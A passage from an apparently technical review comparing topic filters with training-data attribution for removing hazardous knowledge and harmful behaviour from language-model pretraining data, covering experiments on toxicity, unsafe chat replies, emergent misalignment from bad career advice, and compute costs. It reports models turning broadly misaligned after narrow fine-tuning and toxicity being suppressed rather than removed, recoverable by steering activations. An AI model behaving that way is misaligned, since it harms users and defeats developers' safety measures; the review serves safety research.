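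Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved part in an experiment with English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked through, whereas a filter would have let through all of it. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, and in the largest model in this test, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

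The method also worked in the Wikipedia experiment, where the labelling errors occurred naturally. It removed more biology knowledge than either the narrow or the broad filter, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broad one. Restoring the biology knowledge took as much fine-tuning as it did after broad filtering, and about seven times as much as after RMU. General performance was slightly worse, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

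These results are promising for the problem of missed documents, but they come from models with at most 254 million parameters. A commenter on Nardo's post doubted that absorption would work reliably, because the rest of the network might still learn the unwanted knowledge from unlabelled text. The low leakage in Shilov and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, at least for small models.

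The Spanish test was also easier than the real problem because Shilov and colleagues chose the unlabelled stories at random. The documents that a real removal list misses often have different wording or a different main subject, so the reserved part may absorb less from them.

### An example with 400 documents

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and 400 documents in the corpus give the year. This kind of spread is realistic. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 varied short documents about each invented subject to imitate real corpora.

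Half of the 400 documents state the year plainly. The other half reword it, for example by mentioning that the bridge turned 50 in 1987. In each half, three-quarters of the documents are about bridges or engineering, and the rest are travel guides, family histories and the like.

The developer compares a topic filter, which removes 20,000 documents about bridges and engineering, with tracing, which removes the 300 documents with the highest influence scores. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments. The filter removes documents on the topic however they are worded, while tracing finds plain statements of a fact more easily than rewordings.

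| Documents giving the year | In the corpus | Removed by topic filter | Removed by traced list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, about bridges | 150 | 144 | 135 |
| Plain, about something else | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Reworded, about bridges | 150 | 144 | 45 |
| Reworded, about something else | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 400 | 288 | 240 |

The filter leaves 112 documents that give the year, and 100 of them are outside its topic. Lowering its threshold would remove more pages about bridges but few of the travel guides and family histories. To remove those, the developer would have to filter whole new topics, which would also remove much harmless text.

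The traced list misses 160 of the 400 documents that give the year, and 140 of those are reworded. It includes 60 documents outside the topic that the filter could not find, and it removes only 60 documents that don't give the year, compared with 19,712 for the filter. The list is too short, but a longer one would catch more of the rewordings at lower precision. The developer has no simple way to tell when to stop, because nobody knows the total in advance.

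Either way, a large model would probably still learn the year. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, BLOOM answered a quarter of questions correctly when around ten documents named both the subject and the answer. Only about a third of such documents contained enough information to answer the question.

Using both methods would help, because they miss different documents. If their errors are unrelated, about 45 of the 400 documents would remain, and 35 of those would be documents about something else that reword the fact. The developer would still face nearly all the drawbacks of the topic filter. Another option is to use the documents that both methods find as labels for gradient routing and hope that the reserved part of the model absorbs the rest. But Shilov and colleagues tested that on a language and a broad subject, and a single date may not give the reserved part enough to specialise in.

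## Experiments that remove data by attribution score

Several teams have removed real training data by influence score and then retrained a model. These experiments come closest to directly testing tracing as a filter. Removing data by attribution usually worked about as well as filtering text by its content, and sometimes better. But most of the experiments target harmful behaviour, such as toxic language or bad advice, and only one involves pretraining. None compares attribution with a topic filter for hazardous knowledge.

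### Removing influential biology tokens

Quirke and colleagues ran the experiment closest to hazardous knowledge as a case study for their Bergson library. They took O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which contained little knowledge of the unwanted biology, and added some by fine-tuning the model on 130 million tokens. About 85% of the tokens came from the document collection that accompanies WMDP, and the rest came from the mixture O'Brien and colleagues used in the final stage of training.

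They then used MAGIC, which had predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in their accuracy test, to estimate how much each token helped the model with the robust subset of WMDP-Bio. They repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that had helped most, and again without a random 10%. Bergson can leave a token out by setting its loss to zero, which is effectively Rathi and Radford's loss masking.

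Leaving out the influential tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. The scores therefore identified text that mattered to the model's answers, but the effect was small. If the loss covers only the correct answer, as is usual for multiple-choice questions, a rise of 0.062 lowers that answer's probability by about 6%, for example from 40% to 37.6%. Quirke and colleagues don't report accuracy or the loss before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the newly learned biology the removal prevented.

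The queries and the test questions also seem to overlap. Quirke and colleagues computed the scores from the robust subset, and they don't mention holding out any questions for the test. If they used the same questions for both, they chose which data to remove based on the exact questions they later tested. To be useful to a developer, the scores would also have to work for questions that weren't used as queries.

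Random removal is also an easy baseline to beat. In a web corpus, a filter mainly has to find the small share of relevant text, but nearly all the text in this experiment was relevant. A topic filter would have flagged most of the documents and provided no basis for choosing among them. A token classifier like Rathi and Radford's would have been a better comparison, since it could have removed the technical terms and left the connecting words. Quirke and colleagues also don't report scores on other subjects, so we can't tell how much the removal hurt performance on them.

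### Removing toxic text before pretraining

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested removing pretraining data to reduce toxicity. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on one billion tokens of web text. As queries, they used thousands of toxic completions from a public collection of prompts, keeping the test prompts separate. They averaged the gradients of all the queries, scored every training example against the average, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

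Removing data by attribution score worked poorly. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and accuracy at completing passages fell by 13%. An ordinary toxicity classifier did better with a model of the same size, cutting the main toxicity score by 39% and leaving perplexity about the same.

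Coalson and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring examples often contained common tokens, such as punctuation or "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. An example could also be up to 2,048 tokens long, and most of it was usually harmless even if one sentence was not. They made four changes:

1. **Subtraction.** They computed a second average gradient from harmless completions and subtracted it from the toxic one. Suppose a comma scores 5 on the toxic queries and 5 on the harmless ones, while an insult scores 4 and 1. The comma ranks first on the toxic queries alone, but after subtraction it scores 0 and the insult scores 3.
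2. **Smaller units.** They scored every token separately.
3. **Selection.** They started with the documents that had the most and strongest high-scoring tokens, and included one neighbouring token on each side. They stopped when they had selected 2% of all tokens.
4. **Penalty.** Instead of just leaving these tokens out, they trained the model to give them a low probability.

They tested the penalty separately on a model with 410 million parameters, so readers can see how much the attribution scores achieved without it. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 completions for each prompt, scored the most toxic one from 0 to 1, and averaged these scores over all prompts.

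| Treatment | Toxicity of the worst completion | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Accuracy at completing passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 58% | 20.8 | 48% |
| Remove examples that contain banned words | 0.44 | 42% | 20.6 | 47% |
| Remove examples flagged by a toxicity classifier | 0.36 | 33% | 20.6 | 46% |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 0.30 | 26% | 20.8 | 48% |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.14 | 9% | 21.9 | 46% |

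The fourth row is the fair comparison with a filter, because the model simply doesn't learn to predict the selected tokens. Attribution outperformed the classifier here, with no visible loss of general ability. Adding the penalty accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total reduction in toxicity. The penalty also did more damage in larger models, and perplexity rose by 19% and 29% in the two models with about a billion parameters.

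The classifier had one advantage because Coalson and colleagues used it both to filter the data and to judge the completions. But it removed whole examples, whereas the attribution method selected single tokens. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that removing single tokens can make a filter more effective even without attribution. When both methods removed whole examples, the classifier did better, though the attribution scores in that test lacked the subtraction step. Testing a classifier that labels single tokens as toxic would show how much of the later gain came from attribution.

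The method also needed many queries. With 1,000, the toxicity score was 0.24 instead of 0.14. It took about 10,000 queries to get close to the best result, far more than there are questions in WMDP-Bio. A narrow subject may need fewer queries than something as varied as toxicity, but Coalson and colleagues didn't test this.

The penalty may also hide a behaviour without removing it. Coalson and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on toxic and non-toxic prompts, and used the average difference as a "toxicity direction". Shifting an ordinary model's activity along this direction made its output more toxic. In the penalised model, shifting the activity the opposite way produced toxic output for every prompt. They conclude that the penalised model had learned, at least partly, to suppress toxicity. Suppressing hazardous knowledge instead of removing it would be a weakness in an open-weight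 model, because an attacker can also alter the model's internal activity.

### Finding unsafe examples in chat data

Several other experiments, all involving fine-tuning, compare attribution with WildGuard, an openly available language model trained to recognise harmful requests and replies. WildGuard classifies a text by its content, much as a topic filter does.

One test in *DATE-LM* mixes 66 to 97 unsafe replies into 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each method ranks the whole collection and receives a score that summarises its precision at every level of recall, with a maximum of 1. On average over three sets of unsafe replies, WildGuard scored 0.83. LESS, an attribution method that compares gradient directions, scored between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the model.

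The researchers then added about a hundred safe refusals of harmful requests. WildGuard's score hardly changed, but LESS's fell to between 0.37 and 0.52. LESS often flagged the refusals as unsafe, probably because they resemble unsafe replies in style and subject. Hazardous subjects pose a similar problem because a biosafety manual and a dangerous protocol can share much of their vocabulary.

So attribution clearly did worse at detection, but it gave the best results when the researchers removed the 30 top-ranked examples and retrained. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a fully harmful reply, averaged over three models. Each column covers one of the three sets of unsafe replies, and the last row is for models trained without any of them.

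| Removed before training | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 76 | 50 |
| WildGuard's top 30 | 17 | 77 | 52 |
| LESS's top 30 | 13 | 61 | 48 |
| All unsafe replies | 16 | 59 | 46 |

WildGuard ranked the XSTest examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 30 it removed must have been unsafe, but removing them did not help. LESS ranked the examples less accurately, but the ones it removed mattered more. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in their removal test with facts.

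These numbers are unreliable, however. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples appears to work better than removing all 97 unsafe ones, probably by chance. The XSTest percentages for individual models are all multiples of two, which would happen if each model had answered 10 prompts five times. The XSTest query set also contained 10 prompts, so the researchers may have tested the models on the queries themselves. They also retrained only on the collections without safe refusals, where attribution was easier.

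Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, report that attribution can also outperform other methods at detecting unsafe data. They mixed 65 to 97 unsafe replies and a larger number of safe refusals into about 41,600 ordinary conversations. Their method beat the best existing ones by up to 7.5% on the same kind of detection score, and by up to 44.1% in a separate test on gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer.

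In the test with unsafe replies, however, this method relied on a classifier. Pan and colleagues first screened the training data with Llama Guard, another safety classifier. People then checked the flagged examples, which numbered fewer than 200, and the confirmed ones became the queries. The method therefore started with some of the examples it was supposed to find, and it benefited from human review, which the competing classifiers did not have. A developer could still take the same approach to hazardous knowledge, using a topic filter to find the first examples and attribution to look for similar ones.

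Pan and colleagues used confirmed examples as queries because the model's own harmful replies worked badly. A long reply consists mostly of harmless words, which obscure the few that make it unsafe. *DATE-LM* reports that one model's detection score with LESS on JailbreakBench fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.002 when the researchers used the model's own replies as queries. A later version of Pan and colleagues' paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), reduces the effect of neutral words in both the queries and the training data, and again reports better results than a set of mostly classifier-based methods. This problem should be smaller when tracing a fact, because the answer is usually only a few words long.

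### Removing bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad career advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can't easily tell from an example's content how much it contributes to the effect, so attribution is a natural way to estimate it.

Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering by attribution reduced the misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and in some cases more.

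Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give more detail. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test questions, none of which were about choosing a career. They removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

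- Removing random examples barely changed the rate.
- Removing those that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.
- Removing the most influential ones lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55%.

Attribution did better in this test, but the test put WildGuard at a disadvantage. Every example was bad advice, and WildGuard correctly classified all of them as harmful, so it could rank them only by slight differences in its confidence. Paulo and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which half of the advice was good. WildGuard ranked a piece of bad advice above a piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. After removal and retraining, the two methods did about equally well, with EK-FAC very slightly ahead.

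The second test is closer to topic filtering, which has to separate unwanted text from the rest. The first resembles Quirke and colleagues' biology experiment, where nearly all the text was already on the subject. Attribution may therefore be most useful for choosing among documents that a topic filter has already flagged, such as when deciding which virology papers a developer can safely keep.

Paulo and colleagues also handled the overlap between queries and test questions better than the other teams. They used the test questions as queries, but scores based on only half of them worked about as well on the full set. Scores based on one type of question, such as the model's views on humans and AI, also predicted misalignment on other types, such as medical emergencies.

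Even in the test where attribution worked better, the model was still misaligned 40% of the time. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, made the model slightly more misaligned than fine-tuning on all of them, which helps explain why so much misalignment remained. To prevent the behaviour, a developer would have to remove nearly every example, not just the most influential ones.

### Scores from a different model

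A developer who filters a pretraining corpus has to rely on a substitute model's scores. Paulo and colleagues tested this by filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen and Llama models. These scores usually helped, but less than OLMo's own. On the career and education advice, some pairs of models tended to disagree about which examples were influential. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

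Coalson and colleagues found much less of a problem when they computed influence with models of different sizes and designs. The choice of model made only a small difference to the final toxicity. The results may differ because Coalson and colleagues had trained their models on the same web text, whereas Paulo and colleagues used models that different developers had trained on different data. If so, a developer would do better to train a small model on its own corpus than to use a strong one from elsewhere.

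### Filtering with a model's internal activity

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared several ways of scoring data that fall between attribution and classification. They fine-tuned models on four collections in which half of the examples were harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They used a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and compared these methods:

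- **Influence functions** estimate how much an example makes a particular evil reply more likely.
- **Concept Influence** estimates how much an example increases activity along the evil direction.
- **A vector filter** simply measures how active the direction is when the model reads the example. It needs no gradients and is about 20 times as fast, but it doesn't estimate what training on the example would do.

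Concept Influence reduced the evil trait the most in all four collections. The vector filter was competitive on the opinions and the medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble the unwanted behaviour. It did badly on the maths mistakes, sometimes failing completely, because wrong calculations don't resemble the evil trait. Gradient-based methods did better there.

On real data, however, the vector filter did better than attribution, though it takes less compute and works more like a classifier. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil scores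 are tiny, and the main comparison doesn't include a safety classifier like WildGuard.

### Removing facts

*DATE-LM* also has two removal tests with facts, which are closer to the question of hazardous knowledge. The first uses the 285 true facts mentioned earlier. The second uses false facts, which the researchers taught models by swapping names in the training data, such as Canada for Italy. The swaps also made it harder for keyword search to find the right examples.

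For each method, the researchers removed the ten examples it ranked highest (in the second test, ten for each swapped name) and fine-tuned the model again. The table shows the percentage of facts for which the model still gave the original answer, so lower is better. Gradient similarity is a simpler version of LESS, and the researchers report its result only for the false facts.

| Model | True facts, BM25 | True facts, LESS | False facts, BM25 | False facts, LESS | False facts, gradient similarity |
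|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 49 | 37 | 18 | 12 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 36 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39 | 29 | 27 | 23 | 1 |

Attribution performed best in every comparison in the table, even on the true facts, where it had been much worse at finding the supporting examples. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' removal test, which used a different model and different attribution methods. But a cruder attribution method, which doesn't adjust for gradient size, did worse than keyword search on the false facts in two of the three models.

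The percentages exaggerate how much each method removed. The researchers tested only facts that the model had answered the same way five times in a row, so some answers would probably have changed after any retraining. They don't report results for retraining with random examples removed or with nothing removed. As in Yu and colleagues' test, the models may also have known many of the true facts from pretraining, and the removal may only have made them worse at answering that type of question.

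### From behaviour to knowledge

Most of these experiments target propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect are harder to filter out than precise knowledge. The bad-advice experiment fits this view, because the model could already write harmful answers and about 300 examples were enough to make it do so often. Similar training would not get a model to state a date or a measurement that it had never learned and couldn't work out.

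This suggests that the weak results for removing bad advice or toxic documents may understate how well removal would work for facts. If only a limited amount of text teaches a fact, removing that text is more likely to work. But the same argument applies to topic filters, so it doesn't show that attribution is the better choice.

Attribution's advantage over filters may be smaller for knowledge. It helped most when an example's content was a poor guide to its effect, as with the maths mistakes that made a model more evil, but text that teaches advanced virology usually looks like virology. Attribution would help more with facts that models learn from text on other subjects, such as the travel guides in the bridge example.

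Combining queries may also work less well for knowledge than for toxicity. Coalson and colleagues could average thousands of toxic completions because those completions have something in common. Separate facts may share little beyond their subject's vocabulary and the format of the questions. An average over hundreds of biology questions could therefore favour text that makes a model better at biology exams in general, which O'Brien and colleagues' deliberately false papers also seem to have done. Tracing each fact separately would avoid this, but the developer would need a query for every fact.

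Quirke and colleagues could help to settle this by computing the scores from half of the questions in their biology experiment and testing the model on both halves. If the loss rose about equally on both, training on the removed tokens must teach something general, such as vocabulary or exam technique, and the method would be acting as a topic filter. If the loss rose only on the half used to compute the scores, the method would be removing particular facts.

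## What it costs to score a whole corpus

The largest removal experiment scored one billion tokens, while a pretraining corpus can hold trillions. A topic filter can process a whole corpus with about 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Attribution with a model of the same size takes roughly as much computation as a training run, and the most accurate method takes several times that for every query.

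### The cost of a topic filter

In the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, the word list cleared over 90% of the documents, so the classifier had to read only the rest. They estimated how many arithmetic operations their most thorough filter needed on graphics processors, as a share of the operations needed to train the model:

| Step | Share of training computation |
|---|---|
| A large language model labels documents | 0.14% |
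| A language model writes extra examples for the classifier | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on the documents the word list caught | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.83% |

More than half of this was work that a developer wouldn't have to repeat for the next corpus. Even without the word list, running the classifier on every document would take at most about 3% as much computation as training.

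Filtering seems to take more processor time than tracing. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, Nvidia's high-end graphics processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours it took to train one model.

Most of the gap between 0.83% and 18% probably has two causes. The operation count leaves out work done on ordinary processors, including the word search through some 500 million documents, and the GPUs may have sat idle during that work. Training also uses GPUs far more efficiently. Each GPU averaged 558 trillion operations per second in training, compared with about 7 trillion when the classifier's operations are averaged over 2,880 hours. Better engineering could therefore greatly reduce the processor time.

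The compute needed for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model being trained. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained a model ten times as large on the same text, filtering's share of the training compute would have been a tenth as large.

### Why attribution costs about as much as training

Training repeats three steps. The model predicts a batch of text, works backwards through its layers to compute the gradient of the loss, and adjusts its parameters. The first two steps take almost all the computation. Attribution methods such as TrackStar run the same first two steps on every training example, but then compress the gradient and compare it with the query's gradient instead of adjusting the parameters. Scoring a corpus therefore takes about as much computation as training the same model on it once.

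Scoring the whole corpus with gradients would take on the order of 15,000 GPU-hours for O'Brien and colleagues' model, about five times what their filter took. The developer also needs a trained model to compute the gradients, and must train the final model after removing the documents. Without a suitable earlier model, the whole process takes about as much compute as three training runs instead of one.

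A developer who is training a first model anyway can save some of this computation by collecting gradients along the way. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this makes training 17% slower. However, the gradients then come from a model that is still changing, and the early ones come from a model that has learned very little.

Once the gradients have been computed, extra queries take little computation. When Chang and colleagues compared their stored gradients with 5,415 facts, the comparisons took, by a rough count, less than 0.01% as much arithmetic as computing the gradients. But the stored gradients are specific to one model, so a new model requires computing them again.

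### Storing the gradients

Uncompressed, the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 32 gigabytes for every passage, at four bytes per number. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the storage for Chang and colleagues' corpus works out like this:

365 million passages × 65,536 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 95.7 trillion bytes

That is 95.7 trillion bytes, or 87 TB if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, which matches the reported figure. The average passage has about 440 tokens, or less than two kilobytes of text, so each compressed gradient takes up roughly 150 times as much space as its passage.

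A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 94 times as large, so with the same average passage length and compression, the index would take up about 9,000 terabytes. Longer passages would shrink the index, because each passage has one gradient regardless of length. If passages averaged 1,220 tokens, the average document length in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus, the index would take up about 3,200 terabytes. But longer passages also make the scores less precise, because an influential sentence is mixed in with more unrelated text.

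Larger models may need more numbers per passage. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the results for the two smaller models had nearly stopped improving at 65,536 numbers, but those for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving. The team didn't test more numbers because of the memory required.

Computing the gradients for 15 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 360,000 GPU-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training. Their filter would take about 79,000 GPU-hours if it ran no more efficiently at that scale. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients would take more than three million GPU-hours, but the filter would still take about 79,000.

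### How accurate the methods are

The accuracy test that Quirke and colleagues ran on fine-tuned GPT-2 models uses a measure called the linear datamodeling score. It works like this:

1. Remove a random set of training examples, retrain the model and record its loss on a query.
2. Add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict how the loss should have changed.
3. Repeat this for many random sets.
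4. Rank the retrained models by actual loss and by predicted loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The score depends only on whether a method ranks the retrained models in the right order. If the loss rises by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in three retrained models and a method predicts 1, 5 and 6, the method gets a perfect score. The table gives the average over 50 queries. It also includes SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients as constant within each.

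| Method | Correlation | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | The intermediate states of the training run | Several training runs per query |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | A few saved versions of the model | Gradients for each saved version |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | The finished model | One pass over the corpus for each set of queries |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | The finished model | One pass over the corpus, reusable for later queries |

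The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 97% for MAGIC, 15% for SOURCE, 7% for EK-FAC and 3% for TrackStar. A developer who scores a whole corpus with TrackStar therefore learns very little about what retraining would do, at least on this test.

The test may understate how well the methods that need less compute would work as filters. Most examples in a random set have little effect on the query, so a method has to estimate many tiny effects accurately. A filter only has to find the examples with the largest effects, and EK-FAC did that well enough to work in several of the removal experiments.

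The test may also overstate how well MAGIC would work in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) designed it to predict how changing the training data would affect one particular model if the starting point and the order of the data stayed the same. A developer who filters a corpus will usually train a new, larger model on it, so MAGIC's predictions would probably be less precise.

### Why MAGIC is hard to use for pretraining

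MAGIC has to work backwards through the whole training run separately for each query, which, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query, this can still be faster than the alternatives, as it was in their image classifier test, where TRAK and EK-FAC were far slower. But MAGIC's compute rises in proportion to the number of queries, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly changes. Tracing Chang and colleagues' 5,415 facts separately with MAGIC would take as much compute as 16,000 to 27,000 training runs.

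Storage is less of a problem. Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, and for O'Brien and colleagues' model each state would take about 82 gigabytes. Saving all 131,000 would take nearly 11,000 terabytes. MAGIC instead saves a few states and recomputes the rest as needed. Quirke and colleagues added a version that recomputes less but saves more, with the number of saved states growing as the square root of the number of steps. For this model that would be on the order of 360 states, or 30 terabytes.

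MAGIC also requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. If doubling the change roughly doubles the effect, the method can extrapolate to removing the example. Ordinary training is often not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and applying MAGIC only to the steps after that, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data. In a run as long as O'Brien and colleagues', a few hundred steps would cover well under 1% of the text. But Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model tests were all fine-tuning runs, so they don't show that the fix would work in a full pretraining run. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) applied the underlying technique to models of up to 2 billion parameters, including for choosing fine-tuning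 data.

Accuracy also falls as more data is removed. MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the examples, but worse when they removed 20%. A topic filter like O'Brien and colleagues' removes about 8%, and the removed documents are related, so their effects are less likely to simply add up.

Long training runs may make matters worse. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied cheaper methods that also follow the course of training. They removed single examples from single training steps and checked how well each method ranked the effects. Existing methods assumed a simpler optimizer than the one developers actually use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from between 0.37 and 0.48 to between 0.73 and 0.84. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which come from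 removing whole sets of examples.)

Even the corrected method became less accurate when each training step changed the model more, or when more training followed the removed example. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (which controls the size of each step) to 0.28 at the highest. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained with a peak learning rate 50 times that highest rate. The two models aren't directly comparable, but this suggests pretraining is about the hardest case for these methods.

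### Ways to cut the cost

A developer could compute gradients only for documents that a word list flags. With O'Brien and colleagues' list, this would reduce the work to about a twelfth, or somewhat more if the flagged documents are longer than average. Earlier tracing studies narrowed their searches in a similar way, though Chang and colleagues managed without doing so. But the word list would miss the documents for which attribution is most needed, such as those that teach a fact without using the subject's vocabulary. This would matter less if the developer only wanted to decide which flagged documents are safe to keep.

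Scoring the corpus with a small model takes less compute, because the compute needed for a gradient is proportional to the number of parameters. Coalson and colleagues used a stand-in model with 160 million parameters. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, scoring the corpus with a stand-in that size would take about 2% of the compute used to train the larger model, and training the stand-in would take another 2%. Using a small model is the only way to attribute every document with nearly as little compute as a topic filter.

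However, smaller models get fewer facts right. Chang and colleagues' 154-million-parameter model completed 16% of their factual prompts correctly, compared with 32% for the largest. The gap may matter less than it seems, because TrackStar found supporting sentences slightly more easily for facts that the largest model got wrong than for those it got right. The bigger problem is that TrackStar was generally worse at finding supporting text with smaller models.

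Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can score each example as it reads it and then discard the gradient. For a 15-trillion-token corpus, storing one score per passage would take about 140 gigabytes per query, whereas storing the gradients would take 9,000 terabytes in total. Discarding the gradients also removes the need to compress them, which should improve accuracy. But the developer still has to compute every gradient, and has to recompute them all to add a query later, so this method suits a fixed list of facts better than a growing one.

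**Combining queries.** MAGIC can trace a weighted combination of queries with the same compute as a single query. Quirke and colleagues did this in their biology experiment because they needed only the total effect on the test. Separate scores for each query are harder to recover. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate them for 500 queries from fewer, well-chosen combinations. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of the Anthropic experiment.) In a small story-writing model, tracing all 500 queries separately gave a correlation of 0.995. The correlation fell to 0.55 with 100 combinations and 0.39 with 50. Those queries came from unrelated stories, and queries about one subject might combine better.

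A developer could compute influence scores for a sample of the corpus, train a small classifier to predict them from the text, and run it on the rest. This would take little more compute than a topic filter, and Matlin and colleagues recommend something similar.

Training a classifier on attribution scores from a sample of the corpus is unlikely to work for single facts. If 400 documents in a corpus give the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, a 1% sample would contain about four of them, which is too few to learn from. The classifier could also learn only patterns that are visible in the text, so the result would be a topic filter trained on attribution scores instead of expert labels. That could still be an improvement if attribution showed which kinds of virology text raise a model's score on hazardous questions.

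The table shows the computation each option requires as a share of the computation needed to train O'Brien and colleagues' model. Except for the topic filter and MAGIC, the figures are rough calculations, not measurements. A developer who already has a suitable model can skip the computation in the last column.

| Method | Scoring the corpus | Training a model to score with |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | 0.83% | None |
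| Attribution, every document | About 100% | 100% |
| Attribution, only documents the word list catches | About 8% | 100% |
| Attribution with a 160-million-parameter model | About 2% | About 2% |
| Attribution on a 1% sample, then a classifier | 1% to 4% | 100% |
| MAGIC, one query | 300% to 500% | Included |

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Attribution could beat a topic filter in an experiment only because the researchers spent far more on it. Matlin and colleagues propose a test that rules this out. They study how to choose data that makes models more capable, but the same test could apply to removing data.

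They want attribution to reveal which properties make text useful, so that developers can turn those properties into cheap rules for selecting new data. The test has two stages. Researchers first use attribution on one set of documents to find such a rule. They then apply the rule to a separate set, without any more attribution, and compare it with cheaper selection methods. The cost of finding the rule counts in full:

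discovery cost = computing gradients + running queries + trial removals + turning the result into a rule

Methods that need less computation get the same total budget and can use the remainder for more training data or for trying different mixtures. Each method gets at least three training runs. The rule derived from attribution passes if it beats the best competitor on new tasks without lowering scores on other tasks by more than about half a percentage point. If it fails on two different target abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

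The compute budget for competing methods could be very large. In one example, researchers save ten versions of a model during training and compute gradients for each. Doing this for the whole 10-billion-token set with a 1-billion-parameter model would take as much compute as ten training runs for the gradients alone. Methods that need less compute could use nearly all of that budget for something else.

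Training on more data would be the wrong use of extra computation here, since the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge and keep the rest. A fairer test would use that computation to improve the topic filter, and attribution would have to outperform the improved version. One training run takes about 120 times as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues' whole filter. With a fraction of that, a developer could send every document to the classifier, use a much larger classifier, or label single tokens as Rathi and Radford did.

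None of the removal experiments meets this standard. Matlin and colleagues note that even Coalson and colleagues' toxicity results do not show whether attribution would still beat a low-compute token classifier once the compute for influence scores is counted. They expect attribution to be worth the compute mainly when a broad category mixes helpful and harmful documents whose effects cancel out, or when different explanations of why some text matters would lead to different rules.

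## What developers and safety researchers have chosen, and why

Developers who remove hazardous knowledge before training seem to rely on filters that select text by topic. Several research teams have suggested selecting it by influence instead, but mostly as future work. One obstacle is cost, and another is doubt about whether removing a small amount of text achieves much. Fact tracing also requires someone to write down the dangerous facts, a step that topic filters mostly avoid.

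### What the largest developers disclose

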